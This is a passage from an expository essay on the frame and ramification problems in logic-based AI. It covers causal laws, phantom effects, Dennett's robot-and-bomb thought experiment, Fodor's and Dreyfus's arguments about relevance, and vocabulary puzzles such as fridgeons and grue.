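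For the master switch that serves ten lamps, Thielscher's method needs 40 relationships instead of 2,048 versions of the action. A new constraint adds relationships without changing the existing ones. In the worst case, rewriting a complicated constraint as clauses produces exponentially many clauses, but each constraint in a large domain usually concerns only a few fluents.

Someone still has to list the influences, but only the direct ones. Thielscher's list includes the influence of switch 3 on the relay and of the relay on switch 2, and the procedure finds the chain. A listed influence can run opposite to the physical causation. Suppose two switches are wired so that either can turn on a lamp, and we describe an action only as "turn on the light". If we want to infer that the action closes one of the switches, we also have to list an influence from the light to the switches.

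Thielscher proved that his procedure reaches every state that McCain and Turner's condition allows, provided that no law has an "or" in its conclusion. It can therefore be used to find those states without guessing them first. Because the procedure applies laws one at a time, it can also reach states that the condition rejects.

### Action languages and the event calculus

Causal direction isn't tied to any one formalism. An action language is a small notation for direct effects and causal laws, with an exact definition of which changes of state those statements allow. *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* traces the distinction between being true and having a cause back to Lin, and extends an action language called C to one called C+, in which a fluent can have more than two values. A cup's location, for example, can be a single fluent with one value for each place. C+ can also describe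 an action through its attributes, which makes it easier to add details later without rewriting the earlier laws. McCain and Turner (1997), in *Causal Theories of Action and Change*, present a related language that also covers things that change without any action.

The event calculus replaces branching situations with a single timeline. Its formulas state which events initiate or terminate which fluents, and a fluent, once initiated, stays true until an event terminates it. In *The Ramification Problem in the Event Calculus*, Shanahan (1999) showed that the event calculus could handle the standard test cases for indirect effects, including those in which several instantaneous effects interact, with only minor additions.

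*Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Gustafsson and Doherty, 1996) similarly extended a temporal logic called PMON. PMON already had a predicate, Occlude, that exempts a fluent from inertia at a given time. The paper treated a causal law as shorthand for formulas that use Occlude, so the underlying logic hardly had to change.

### Gear wheels that start by themselves

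Causal laws can form a circle. Two interlocked gear wheels need four laws:

turning1 ⇒ turning2

turning2 ⇒ turning1

¬turning1 ⇒ ¬turning2

¬turning2 ⇒ ¬turning1

Each law is correct, since starting or stopping either wheel starts or stops the other. But suppose both wheels are still and someone simply waits. If we translate the laws into "if and only if" formulas, in the style of successor state axioms, then a wheel is turning after the wait if and only if it has a cause to turn. Neither wheel was turning before and waiting has no direct effects, so the only possible cause is the other wheel:

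after(turning1) ≡ after(turning2)

after(turning2) ≡ after(turning1)

These formulas are true if both wheels stay still, but also if both start turning, each because of the other. The second case is a phantom effect, one that the formulas allow but that could never happen. It arises because the formulas require every change to have a cause but don't require the chain of causes to start anywhere.

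The smallest possible causal cycle is a law that p causes p, which Lin discusses in his 2003 paper. The law becomes after(p) ≡ after(p) ∨ before(p). If p was true, it stays true, but if p was false, the formula is satisfied whether or not p becomes true. The law ought to have no content, yet adding it removes the guarantee that p stays false by inertia.

McCain and Turner's original condition avoids this problem. In the phantom state, both wheels have changed, so S ∩ S′ is empty, and waiting adds no direct effects. Without premises, the four laws imply nothing about either wheel, so the condition rejects the candidate state. Strass and Thielscher note that the action language B handles circles correctly, while C treats indirect effects much as Lin's formulas do.

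Van Belleghem, Denecker and Theseider Dupré (1998), in *A Constructive Approach to the Ramification Problem*, rule out phantom effects by reading causal laws as an inductive definition. Such a definition builds up a set from a starting point. For example, 0 is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2. A number is even only if we can reach it from 0 in finitely many steps. In the same way, an effect occurs only if it has a finite proof from the actions that took place and facts about the starting state.

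If someone starts wheel 1, the proof that wheel 2 turns has two steps: wheel 2 turns because wheel 1 turns, and wheel 1 turns because someone started it. If someone only waits, any attempt to prove that a wheel turns either relies on an action that nobody performed or alternates between the two wheels forever. Neither counts as a proof, so both wheels stay still.

Some effects depend on the absence of others. Van Belleghem and colleagues add an alarm that goes off if wheel 1 starts turning and wheel 2 doesn't. We can't tell whether the alarm has a cause until we have settled what happens to wheel 2, so the order of reasoning matters. Their method starts with every effect undecided. A first pass establishes that both wheels turn, and a second establishes that the alarm stays silent. An effect that depends on its own absence can remain permanently undecided. Laws can also lead to a contradiction.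 For example, if p's becoming true causes p to be false, an action that makes p true causes p to be both true and false. In either case, the method treats the action as impossible.

First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", can't express inductive definitions in general. Strass and Thielscher wanted to stay within first-order logic, so they used loop formulas, which Lin and Yuting Zhao had developed for answer set programming. A loop is a set of fluent values in which each can bring about every other through a chain of laws within the set. The gear wheels have two loops, one in which both wheels turn and one in which both are still. The added formulas guarantee that a loop can't bring about any of its own values unless something outside activates it, either a direct effect of the action on a member of the loop or a causal law that leads into the loop from elsewhere. Waiting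 activates neither loop, so both wheels keep their present state, and the phantom effect now contradicts the axioms.

The number of loops can grow exponentially with the number of fluents. Twenty gear wheels in a row have only 190 loops, because each loop of turning wheels is an unbroken stretch of two or more wheels. If each of twenty fluents could directly cause every other, any two or more of them would form a loop, which makes 1,048,555 loops. To ensure that laws with variables have a finite list of loops, Strass and Thielscher also had to restrict how the laws can be written. For instance, the cause in a law can't mention an object that its effect doesn't mention.

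### When the order of effects matters

In the circuit with a light detector, minimal change wrongly ruled out the outcome in which the light flashes before the relay opens switch 2, setting off the detector. Thielscher's procedure starts with all three switches closed and allows both outcomes, because the relationships can apply in different orders:

| | If the relay acts first | If the lamp acts first |
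|---|---|---|
| 1 | sw1 causes relay if sw3 | sw1 causes light if sw2 |
| 2 | relay causes ¬sw2 | light causes detect |
| 3 | | sw1 causes relay if sw3 |
| 4 | | relay causes ¬sw2 |
| 5 | | ¬sw2 causes ¬light |
| Result | Detector off | Detector on |

McCain and Turner's condition rules out the state in which the detector is on. The condition uses only the starting and final states, but the light was on only between them, so we can't derive that the detector had any light to register. Strass and Thielscher mention a similar example, by Kakas, Michael and Miller, in which someone switches on a faulty circuit. A current flows and blows the fuse, which stops the current. There is no current before or after, but without the current the fuse would still be intact.

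Following the effects in sequence can also produce results that make no sense. Thielscher, in *Reasoning About Actions*, describes a bowl of soup on a table. If someone lifts only one side of the table, the soup spills and stains the tablecloth. If someone lifts both sides together, it stays in the bowl. Two constraints describe the table:

- Each side is either on the ground or in the air, and never both.
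- If one side is in the air and the other is not, there is a stain.

Suppose the direct effects of lifting both sides of the table are that neither the left side nor the right side is on the ground. The procedure can then first infer that the left side is in the air. Because only that side is in the air so far, it infers that the tablecloth is stained. It then infers that the right side is in the air too. The table ends up level, but the tablecloth has a stain that nothing in the world could have caused.

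Thielscher explains that the two constraints are of different kinds. The one about the ground and the air is a steady constraint, which can't fail even for an instant. The one about the stain is a stabilizing constraint, which can fail briefly after an action, before the indirect effects occur. For example, a room still has fresh air just after someone blocks its last duct. Effects that follow from steady constraints are instantaneous, while those that follow from stabilizing constraints take at least a little time. The corrected procedure therefore applies relationships from steady constraints until all those constraints are satisfied, then applies one relationship from a stabilizing constraint, and repeats. Both sides of the table are now in the air before the procedure checks for a stain, so it doesn't predict one.

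The correction requires someone to classify every constraint. It also treats all real delays as equally long, so it still allows both outcomes for the light detector. Thielscher considered this appropriate, because people usually reason about such circuits without knowing how many milliseconds each part takes. But if we know that the relay is slower than the lamp, the procedure can't use that information.

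Van Belleghem and colleagues object to the sequence itself. Their example is a digital counter that goes up by one whenever the voltage on an output line changes from 0 to 1. No state constraint connects the count with the current voltages, since the same voltages can occur at any count. If the counter is at 7 and the voltage rises, no constraint is violated, so Thielscher's procedure can stop without changing the count. If it does raise the count to 8, the same relationship applies again, so the count can rise to 9 or any higher number.

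They argue that causal laws should describe how effects spread, whether or not a constraint is involved. In their version, all the laws that apply take effect together, and the result is unique unless the author writes that one thing "possibly causes" another. A law can also respond to a combination of fluents:

initiating ¬(up_left ↔ up_right) causes spill if on_table

"Initiating" means that the formula was false before the action and becomes true. Lifting both sides together never makes the formula true, so nothing spills and there is no need to classify constraints. However, any real delay needs its own explicit rule. For the light detector, someone would have to specify that the relay takes time to open switch 2, which Thielscher's procedure leaves unspecified.

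### Correct relative to the stated laws

Strass and Thielscher combined several of these ideas in one system. In their laws, an effect can depend on the state before the action as well as the state after it. Their version of the table example needs both, because the bowl also falls off when the table tilts. The soup spills if the right side goes up, the bowl was on the table before the action, and the left side is down afterward. If the law required the bowl to be on the table afterward, the soup would never spill.

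They define the meaning of a set of laws by a construction. It begins with the action's direct effects and adds each indirect effect whose cause is already in the collection, until nothing more can be added. It then updates the starting state with the whole collection. A state is a possible next state if this construction produces it. (The construction also has to consult the proposed final state, since some laws have conditions on it.) Separately, they translate the laws into axioms of first-order logic, including the formulas for loops. They then prove two theorems about the translation:

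- **Soundness.** Whenever the axioms are true of an action and the states before and after it, the construction also allows that change of state.
- **Completeness.** Whenever the construction allows a change of state, the axioms are true of it.

Soundness was the harder of the two properties to achieve, because axioms that let two gear wheels start each other would violate it. Together, the theorems show that the axioms allow exactly the same results as the construction. A program can therefore translate a written list of causal laws into axioms, from which ordinary deduction can find exactly the indirect effects that follow from the laws.

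Both theorems compare the axioms with a construction that uses the same list of laws, so neither theorem depends on whether the laws are true. If the list includes a false law, the axioms yield false effects. If two laws give a fluent opposite values at the same time, the axioms become inconsistent. The construction can also be a poor model of the domain. Strass and Thielscher acknowledge that it can't directly reproduce the blown fuse, because it can't represent a current that flows only between the starting state and the final state.

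Missing causal laws are harder to notice. In one of Strass and Thielscher's examples, a paper aeroplane is lying under the table, and the spilled soup wets it, so it can't fly. With a law about soup and paper and another about wet paper and flight, the axioms yield this effect without any change to the description of lifting the table. Without those laws, inertia implies that the aeroplane can still fly, so the axioms prove something false even though the soundness and completeness theorems still hold. Strass and Thielscher leave the choice of laws to whoever describes the domain. Thielscher had earlier remarked that nobody can expect to derive an indirect effect if nothing in the description hints at it.

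## Relevance and the philosophers' frame problem

Strass and Thielscher's axioms yield every indirect effect that follows from the stated laws. A robot could have such axioms and a domain description containing every true law and fact it could need, but it would still have to find the few that matter to its plan in time to use them.

Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, and their dispute with AI researchers is easier to follow if we separate three questions. The question of representation is the original frame problem, which default rules and successor state axioms solve. The question of computation, a version of Thielscher's inferential frame problem, is how to work out what an action changes without also working through everything it leaves unchanged. The question of relevance is how a reasoner could know that it has considered everything that affects the outcome.

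### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces the problem with a story about a robot called R1. Its spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room, and a time bomb in the room will soon go off. R1 finds the key, works out that pulling the wagon out will bring the battery out, and does so. But the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 knows this and still does not realize that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb out with the battery.

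The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The next model, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones and has instructions to ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

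R1 fails on representation. The description of its action mentions the battery but not the bomb, and anything the description omits is assumed to stay where it is. Dennett finds the same fault in the STRIPS assumption that an action changes only what its definition mentions. Under that assumption, a plan to carry a plate to the table would leave the turkey sandwich's filling in the kitchen. This is the ramification problem. A law that whatever is on the wagon moves with it would correct R1's mistake.

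R1D1 fails because it runs out of time to compute. It would eventually have deduced the consequence involving the bomb, but a faster processor would not reliably save it, because an action has infinitely many true consequences. For example, if the wheels turn twelve times, they also turn fewer than thirteen times, fewer than fourteen times, and so on.

R2D1 fails because it has to derive each implication before testing its relevance. Even if the test classifies every implication correctly, R2D1 does at least as much work as R1D1. It could stop early only if it could establish that none of the remaining implications mattered. Adding axioms about relevance would not help. Dennett cites Marvin Minsky's point that a monotonic logic would still produce all the unwanted theorems, along with new ones stating that the unwanted ones are irrelevant.

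Better knowledge alone would not solve the frame problem either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to pick out the belief about the bomb. Dennett concludes that the frame problem is different from the problem of induction, which is about what to believe given the evidence, because a robot could believe exactly what it should and still fail to use the right belief in time.

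### Letting sleeping dogs lie

The usual answer to the computational question is to update what an action affects and leave the rest alone, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most symbolic AI programs use some version of it. Schubert later proved that one version is sound when the list of causes is complete.

Combined with causal laws, the strategy handles the wagon example well. Suppose the robot stores each fact under the names of the objects involved. When the wagon moves, the robot looks up what is on it, finds the battery and the bomb, and updates their positions without considering the walls. The time this takes depends on how many things are on the wagon, not on how many other facts the robot has stored. The bomb in Dennett's story would therefore be fairly easy for a program with the right causal law and a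 good index.

Other cases are harder because the strategy doesn't determine which facts are safe to leave alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a robot taking a cup from a cupboard might ignore a spoon in the cup because its goal doesn't involve a spoon. R1 treated the bomb in much the same way. A robot can safely assume that everything else is unchanged only after it has found all the changes, so it still has to work out which facts are relevant.

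Whether a fact is relevant can also depend on apparently unrelated facts. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, illustrates this by varying Dennett's story. If the battery is on the floor, the robot can carry it out and ignore the bomb on the wagon. If the temperature outside is −100°C, cold enough to freeze the bomb, the robot can safely pull the wagon out. An index of facts under "wagon" and "bomb" would not lead the robot to check the temperature unless it already linked bombs to cold.

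McDermott and Hayes objected that the philosophers were discussing a different problem. Hayes wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas" (quoted in Sperber and Wilson, 1996, *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*). *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (Dietrich and Fields, 1995) distinguishes an outside view, in which a designer has to find suitable axioms and methods of inference, from an inside view, in which the machine has to decide which of its beliefs to reconsider. The difference matters because a designer may have years to find the right axioms, while the machine has to decide before it is too late to act.

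Hayes was right about the name, since Dennett admits to appropriating it. But Dennett argues that solving the narrow problem may only move the difficulty to another part of the broader one. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) considers the philosophers' problems only superficially related to the original, but accepts that we must answer them to understand human thought as computation.

### Fodor's argument

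Jerry Fodor doubted that computation could solve the problem of relevance, because of a difference between perception and thought. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) infers from this that vision is a module, a system that can use only some of what a person knows. Thinking has no such limit, since it can combine information from any subject.

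His argument about relevance, which he developed over several works, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any belief may bear on the consequences of an action.
2. Whether it does depends on the thinker's whole body of beliefs.
3. Computation responds only to local features of the symbols it operates on, such as their form and grammar.
4. Therefore, computation cannot settle what is relevant.

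#### Any belief may matter

Fodor calls the openness described in the first premise "isotropy". His model is science, where, in a phrase that Dietrich and Fields quote, "our botany constrains our astronomy". In everyday life, too, a seemingly irrelevant fact such as today's date can bear on whether it is safe to walk through a wood, if the hunting season opened yesterday.

The premise that any belief may be relevant is plausible, but it doesn't follow that a thinker has to check every belief on every occasion. A system can have access to everything it knows and still be fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search engine, which can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second.

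The same article points out that fast indexing doesn't solve the harder problem of thinking to search for bananas and mandolins in the first place. Stored associations can supply the search terms when experience or a designer has already connected two subjects, but they help less when the connection is new.

Without such associations, the search soon becomes hopeless. Suppose a robot has a million beliefs and can check a million items per second. It can check every belief individually in one second. But some beliefs matter only in combination, like those about the bomb and the cold. A million beliefs form about 500 billion pairs, which would take nearly six days to check. Checking every group of three would take more than 5,000 years.

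#### The whole body of beliefs

The second premise also comes from Fodor's comparison with science. How well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on how the hypothesis fits with everything else we accept, for example whether it makes our overall theory simpler. Fodor called this property "Quineian", after W. V. Quine, and thought that ordinary beliefs have it too.

Sperber and Wilson reply that nobody reasons this way. When choosing a main course for Granny, you may settle on osso bucco because she likes Italian food, praises a restaurant known for that dish, and complains that you always serve her kedgeree. After many years you have far more evidence about her tastes, including her remark that good veal is now impossible to find, but you don't use all of it. They add that a duty to consider all the available evidence would seem to extend beyond your own memory to libraries and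 other people's memories.

Dietrich and Fields argue that no computer could meet Fodor's standard, partly because we often can't tell what was relevant until afterwards. They add that a computer can simulate any physical system in as much detail as physics allows, so no physical system could meet the standard either. If they are right, brains don't meet it, and we don't need a theory of how they do.

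The comparison with science is disputed. Pinker (2005), in *So how does the mind work*, objects that Fodor confuses common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia, and that the supposed gap between human thought and computational models may therefore be an illusion. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016) defends a modified version of the comparison, in which everyday thought resembles scientific inference, but not exactly as Fodor claimed. Even if the comparison holds, the example of Granny shows that people form reasonable beliefs from a small part of the evidence, so the second premise is more plausible as an ideal than as a description of how people think.

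#### Local features

Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reconstruct Fodor's argument. One of his examples is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. This thought complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. The mental sentence has the same local features in both cases, so Fodor concluded that the complication can't depend on those features alone.

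Trying to avoid this by letting a sentence's features change with the plan it belongs to would defeat the purpose of the theory, as Ludwig and Schneider point out. The theory is supposed to explain how the same thought contributes to different plans, so it has to be able to identify the same sentence in each of them.

They set out Fodor's reasoning in ten steps and argue that it is self-defeating, because his own definitions and assumptions show that one of its premises is false. A simple program also shows that local operations can handle the wind example. The program stores the rule "sailing needs wind" under "sail" and "driving needs fuel" under "drive". Given a plan to sail, it looks up the sailing rule and finds a conflict with "no wind tomorrow". Given a plan to drive, it looks up the driving rule and finds no conflict. Each step only compares symbols. The belief stays the same in both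 cases, but its effects differ because the program compares it with different rules.

Fodor's argument therefore doesn't show that computation can't judge relevance. However, Ludwig and Schneider distinguish this argument from the relevance problem, and refuting the argument doesn't solve the problem. The program succeeds because someone stored the right rule in the right place. If the marina is closed tomorrow and nothing links sailing to marinas, the program will approve the plan.

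### When to stop thinking

Fodor also called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A reasoner has to think long enough to notice the bomb, but stop early enough to act before it explodes.

A common reply is that people don't solve this problem perfectly either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that novice chess players overlook the consequences of a move even though they have all the information they need. Dennett gives the example of people moving a piano, who can walk through the whole operation in advance and still run into an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suggests that we may avoid painting ourselves into a corner less by planning well than by remembering stories about people who got stuck that way and checking our progress as we go.

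Theories of bounded rationality, which the economist Herbert Simon pioneered, judge a reasoner by how well it uses its limited time and memory. By that standard, a robot that overlooks a remote consequence may have reasoned well, because looking for it would have taken too much time or memory.

Fodor answered that a heuristic, or rule of thumb, for limiting what we consider still needs a boundary, and that human limitations don't determine where that boundary lies. A robot could save time by considering only the first ten of its beliefs in alphabetical order, but those would probably not be relevant to its task. People also consider only a few things, but these usually include the ones they need, and a theory of bounded rationality has to explain that success as well as their mistakes.

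Sperber and Wilson offer a partial explanation. They define a piece of information as more relevant the more it changes our beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose you have a lottery ticket, and the prizes are $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant than "You have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because it tells you more for no more effort. It is also more relevant than a convoluted statement from which you could calculate that you have won $500.

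Nobody could calculate the effort and benefit of every possible thought, since the calculation would use up the effort it was meant to save. Sperber and Wilson propose that the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and remember. It then gives more effort to a line of thought while that line produces results, and drops it when it stops producing them. Several lines of thought compete for attention, so even someone who deliberates as much as Hamlet eventually moves on to something else.

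This works only if what comes to mind easily tends to be useful. They argue that evolution and learning have made this so. We notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and seeing a snake brings to mind what we know about snakes. They also concede that following such a rule means abandoning some thoughts with great hidden potential, and think this is partly why scientific discoveries are rare.

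That weakness matters for predicting side effects because the early steps of a harmful chain can be uninteresting. Suppose the lamp shines on a sensor, which opens a door, which lets the cat out. A reasoner that stops at the sensor because it seems uninteresting won't predict the cat's escape. It also can't tell how much it is missing without reasoning further.

Fodor was right that appealing to human limits doesn't explain the boundary between what a robot considers and what it ignores. Evolution, a designer or the robot's own experience might still produce a useful boundary, and we can test one by counting how often plans that rely on it fail. A good record would justify some confidence in the robot's next plan, but the robot still wouldn't know that nothing beyond the boundary matters this time.

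### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

One way to draw the boundary is to specify in advance what is relevant in each kind of situation. Marvin Minsky's "frames" and Roger Schank's "scripts" did this with stereotypes that held standard expectations for familiar situations. Dennett describes the approach as an attempt to solve in advance the frame problems a system is likely to face. Such systems did well when events matched their stereotypes but could not recover gracefully from unexpected events.

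The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a more general objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with the same cup. If the robot is making tea, the relevant consequence of taking the cup out is that the robot can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant consequence is that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A list of what matters in each context is useful only if the robot can recognize which context it is in. To do that, it has to pick out the relevant features of the scene. But which features are relevant depends on a wider context, which the robot also has to recognize, and so on without end.

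Gryz illustrates the first step of this regress with a drawing of a face. To see that two dots are eyes, we must already recognize the drawing as a face, but the dots are part of what makes it look like one.

We can stop the regress by using cues that mean the same thing in every context, but a robot that always treated a smoke alarm as an emergency would evacuate the building whenever somebody burned toast. Dreyfus raised a similar objection to the robots of Rodney Brooks, whose work inspired a movement to build robots without the usual internal models. Dreyfus thought these robots avoided the frame problem instead of solving it, because they responded to fixed features of their surroundings and not to context.

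Another way to avoid the regress is to settle the context and its features together, so that neither has to be identified first. We guess that the drawing shows a face, check whether the dots are where the eyes should be, and keep the guess if the other marks fit as well. Reiter's default logic tests a complete set of beliefs in a similar way. But the method needs good guesses, and if the right one is missing, it may accept a wrong one that fits fairly well.

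Dreyfus thought the frame problem came from a mistaken picture of the mind. Gryz explains that, for Dreyfus, most everyday activity depends on skills and on having a body in a particular situation, with little conscious reasoning about facts. If we aren't sorting through facts, we don't need a rule for ignoring most of them. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, says Dreyfus believed the problem arises partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

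This is plausible for reaching for a door handle, but less so for an unfamiliar plan, such as rewiring a house, where we most need to predict side effects. Dreyfus answered that our general familiarity with how things behave lets us step back and work out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he doesn't explain how we do this.

It also describes a proposal by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, in which many specialized processes in the brain run in parallel and share the work of determining relevance. A "global workspace" then combines their contributions into a single sequence of states. No central process would have to search through everything, but each specialized process would still need a way to detect when it had something to contribute.

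### What "more or less solved" covers

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the frame problem, Shanahan judges the technical problem to be "more-or-less solved". He means that logic-based AI now has several adequate ways to represent the effects of actions without a mass of frame axioms. He acknowledges that a full solution must also handle indirect effects, simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and continuous change, and that researchers are still making improvements.

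The judgement is reasonable about representation, but it doesn't extend to relevance, which the same article describes as a genuine threat to anyone who explains thinking as inference over stored sentences. The judgement also doesn't guarantee that a domain description is true. Lormand complains that Reiter's method avoids frame axioms by adopting "hugely and implausibly bold" ones, such as the assumption that we know every possible cause of an effect.

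Gryz doubted even Shanahan's narrow claim that the problem was solved. In 2013 he asked why, if it was, we still lacked the thinking machines it had prevented us from building. He thought it more likely that researchers had lost faith in solving it with logic. But the lack of such machines was weak evidence against Shanahan's claim, because a robot could have a perfect method for representing non-effects and still lack most of the knowledge it needed, or be as slow as R2D1 at finding it. Some philosophers argue that the wider problem also arises for neural networks, and experiments can help to test this claim.

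Philosophers also still debate the division of the mind that Fodor relied on. Carruthers (2003), in *On Fodor's Problem*, asks whether a mind made mostly of modules could produce the flexible and creative thought distinctive of humans. One argument for such a mind is that only modules would keep its computations manageable. Skansi (2026), in *How the Physical Symbols Systems Hypothesis and the Modularity Hypothesis are Reformulations*, argues that Fodor's theory of modules is largely the same as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's older hypothesis that manipulating symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. If the two are equivalent, it is hard to see how Fodor could accept modules and still doubt that computation explains the rest of thought.

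Answering the question of relevance would not resolve Fodor's separate objection that inertia presupposes a choice of fluents that tend to persist. To illustrate this, he invented a property, being a "fridgeon", that every particle in the universe gains or loses whenever someone switches Fodor's fridge on or off.

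## What counts as a change, and as a side effect

Fodor calls a particle a "fridgeon" exactly when his fridge is on, so turning on the fridge makes every particle a fridgeon. This example challenges the usual justification for inertia, which is that most things stay the same when somebody acts.

Suppose a description of Fodor's kitchen has 1,000 fluents, and switching on the fridge changes only one of them, "the fridge is on". That is 0.1 per cent of the fluents, so inertia looks like a good rule. Now add a fluent for whether each of a million particles is a fridgeon, meaning a particle that exists while the fridge is on. The same action changes 1,000,001 fluents out of 1,001,000, or 99.9 per cent, although nothing different has happened in the kitchen. We can't say how many things an action changes, or list all its effects, until we have chosen a vocabulary.

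Shanahan replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that fridgeons are easy to represent. One formula is enough:

fridgeon(x, s) ≡ particle(x) ∧ on(fridge, s)

This covers every particle in every situation, so the description of switching on the fridge need only mention the fridge. A program doesn't have to store which particles are fridgeons, because it can check whether the fridge is on when asked. Shanahan grants that this doesn't answer Fodor's real point, which is that inertia is a reasonable assumption only for the right objects and predicates. We still need a principle that includes "the lamp is on" and excludes "fridgeon".

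Hayes didn't think AI researchers had to supply one. Seager reports in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* that Hayes complained they were looking for a notation while Fodor was asking about its content. Seager answers that somebody has to fill in the notation before a robot can act, and that a general intelligence is supposed to work in any domain.

Gryz points out that an elementary particle's location, which is a natural property, changes even more often than an invented one such as whether the particle is a fridgeon. We ignore both because neither matters to our everyday actions, so Gryz suggests that the question of vocabulary may just be the problem of relevance again. This is convincing for fridgeons, which a program can ignore without getting anything else wrong, but less convincing when two vocabularies are equally relevant to a task and lead to different predictions.

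### Two vocabularies, two predictions

Lamps A and B are both off, and someone turns on lamp A. One way to describe the lamps uses the fluents "A is on" and "B is on". Another uses "A is on" and "the lamps match", where the lamps match if both are on or both are off. Each vocabulary can express everything the other can. For example, B is on exactly when either A is on and the lamps match, or A is off and they don't. But inertia gives different results:

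| | Using "A is on" and "B is on" | Using "A is on" and "the lamps match" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | A off, B off | A off, lamps match |
| Direct effect | A on | A on |
| What inertia preserves | B off | Lamps match |
| Prediction | Only A is on | Both lamps are on |

In *The Frame Problem and the Semantics of Classical Proofs*, White describes this as a general feature of circumscription, which can yield different predictions from logically equivalent languages. In the simplest kind of logic, which has no variables, a suitable choice of basic fluents can produce any outcome consistent with the axioms and the action's direct effects. McCain and Turner's causal theories are less sensitive to vocabulary, but White finds that the problem remains. These theories treat a fluent's persistence as needing no further explanation, so someone still has to decide which properties count as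 fluents.

"The lamps match" is sometimes a reasonable choice. If one switch controls both lamps, turning on A also turns on B, and the second vocabulary gives the right answer without an extra law. Choosing fluents therefore means making a claim about how the world works.

We can also make that claim explicitly with Reiter's successor state axioms, which list every cause of every change. We could translate these axioms from one vocabulary to the other and get the same predictions. For separately wired lamps, the axiom for "the lamps match" would state that turning on A ends a match if B is off and creates one if B is on. The vocabulary affects the prediction only where the domain description doesn't specify whether something changes and we rely on inertia instead.

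### Grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already found a similar dependence on vocabulary in reasoning from experience. Before some future moment t, an object is "grue" if it is green, and from t onwards it is grue if it is blue. Every green emerald that anyone has examined so far was therefore also grue. The same observations seem to support two contradictory predictions about emeralds after t: that they will still be green, and that they will still be grue, which would mean being blue.

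The frame default has the same difficulty. Suppose an emerald is lying on a shelf just before t and nobody touches it. The emerald stays green if we apply the default to "green", but turns blue if we apply it to "grue". A default theory with both fluents has two extensions, like the one about Nixon's pacifism. This is the reverse of the fridgeon case, where an unchanged particle counts as changed, because an emerald that turns blue at t is still grue and so counts as unchanged.

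White explains that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a particular time. Goodman's companion term, "bleen", applies to blue things before t and green things from t onwards. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before t and bleen from then on", so for that person "green" is the term that mentions a time. We can't choose between the two vocabularies by logic alone. White concludes that the properties we expect to persist must somehow reflect the causal structure of the world.

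Hayes answered that anyone building a reasoning program has "plenty of pragmatic reasons" to prefer green to grue. Seager replied that a person with those reasons has already chosen the right categories and only has to transfer them to the machine. Transferring them is good enough for many purposes. For example, a designer can leave "grue" out of a household robot's vocabulary without solving Goodman's problem.

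A system that learns its own categories lacks this protection. Seager gives the example of an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of a volcano, foxes, bananas, an ambulance and an abaya. After changes that people could barely see, it labelled all five as a mushroom. Seager suggests that such systems use peculiar categories that mostly overlap with ours. The example shows that agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence of agreement elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the classifier had learned anything like "grue".

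### Is the frame problem a case of induction?

Inductive inference takes us from what we have observed to what we haven't. For example, we expect the next loaf of bread to be nourishing because similar loaves have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* traces the problem of justifying such inferences to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739).

James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of Hume's problem of induction. He wrote that both are about justifying some inferences about the future as opposed to others. Hayes published a reply. Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, reports that Fetzer still saw the frame problem as a special case of induction, while Hayes and Kenneth Ford thought that many of the problems people had grouped together were distinct. J. van Brakel had classified the frame problem as a special case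 of the problem of complete description.

Hayes's view is more persuasive about the original problem. He and McCarthy had no doubt that a telephone survives the opening of a telephone book. They lacked a short way to write this down, and observing more telephones would not have given them one. Fetzer's view fits Fodor's question better. Our reasons for expecting "green" to persist and "grue" not to come largely from experience, and Goodman showed that experience supports a prediction only once we have chosen suitable predicates.

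Harnad thought the frame problem was a symptom of the fact that the symbols in a logic-based program mean something only because people interpret them. He proposed connecting the symbols to a robot's own ability to detect, sort and handle things. This suggests a reason to exclude "fridgeon" from the basic vocabulary, since a robot could detect fridgeons only by checking the fridge. The same reason doesn't exclude "grue", because until t a grue detector and a green detector would respond to the same things.

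### Side effects need a baseline

A plan's side effects are changes that the plan caused. Even with a settled vocabulary, finding them requires comparing the world before and after the plan and also knowing what would have happened without it.

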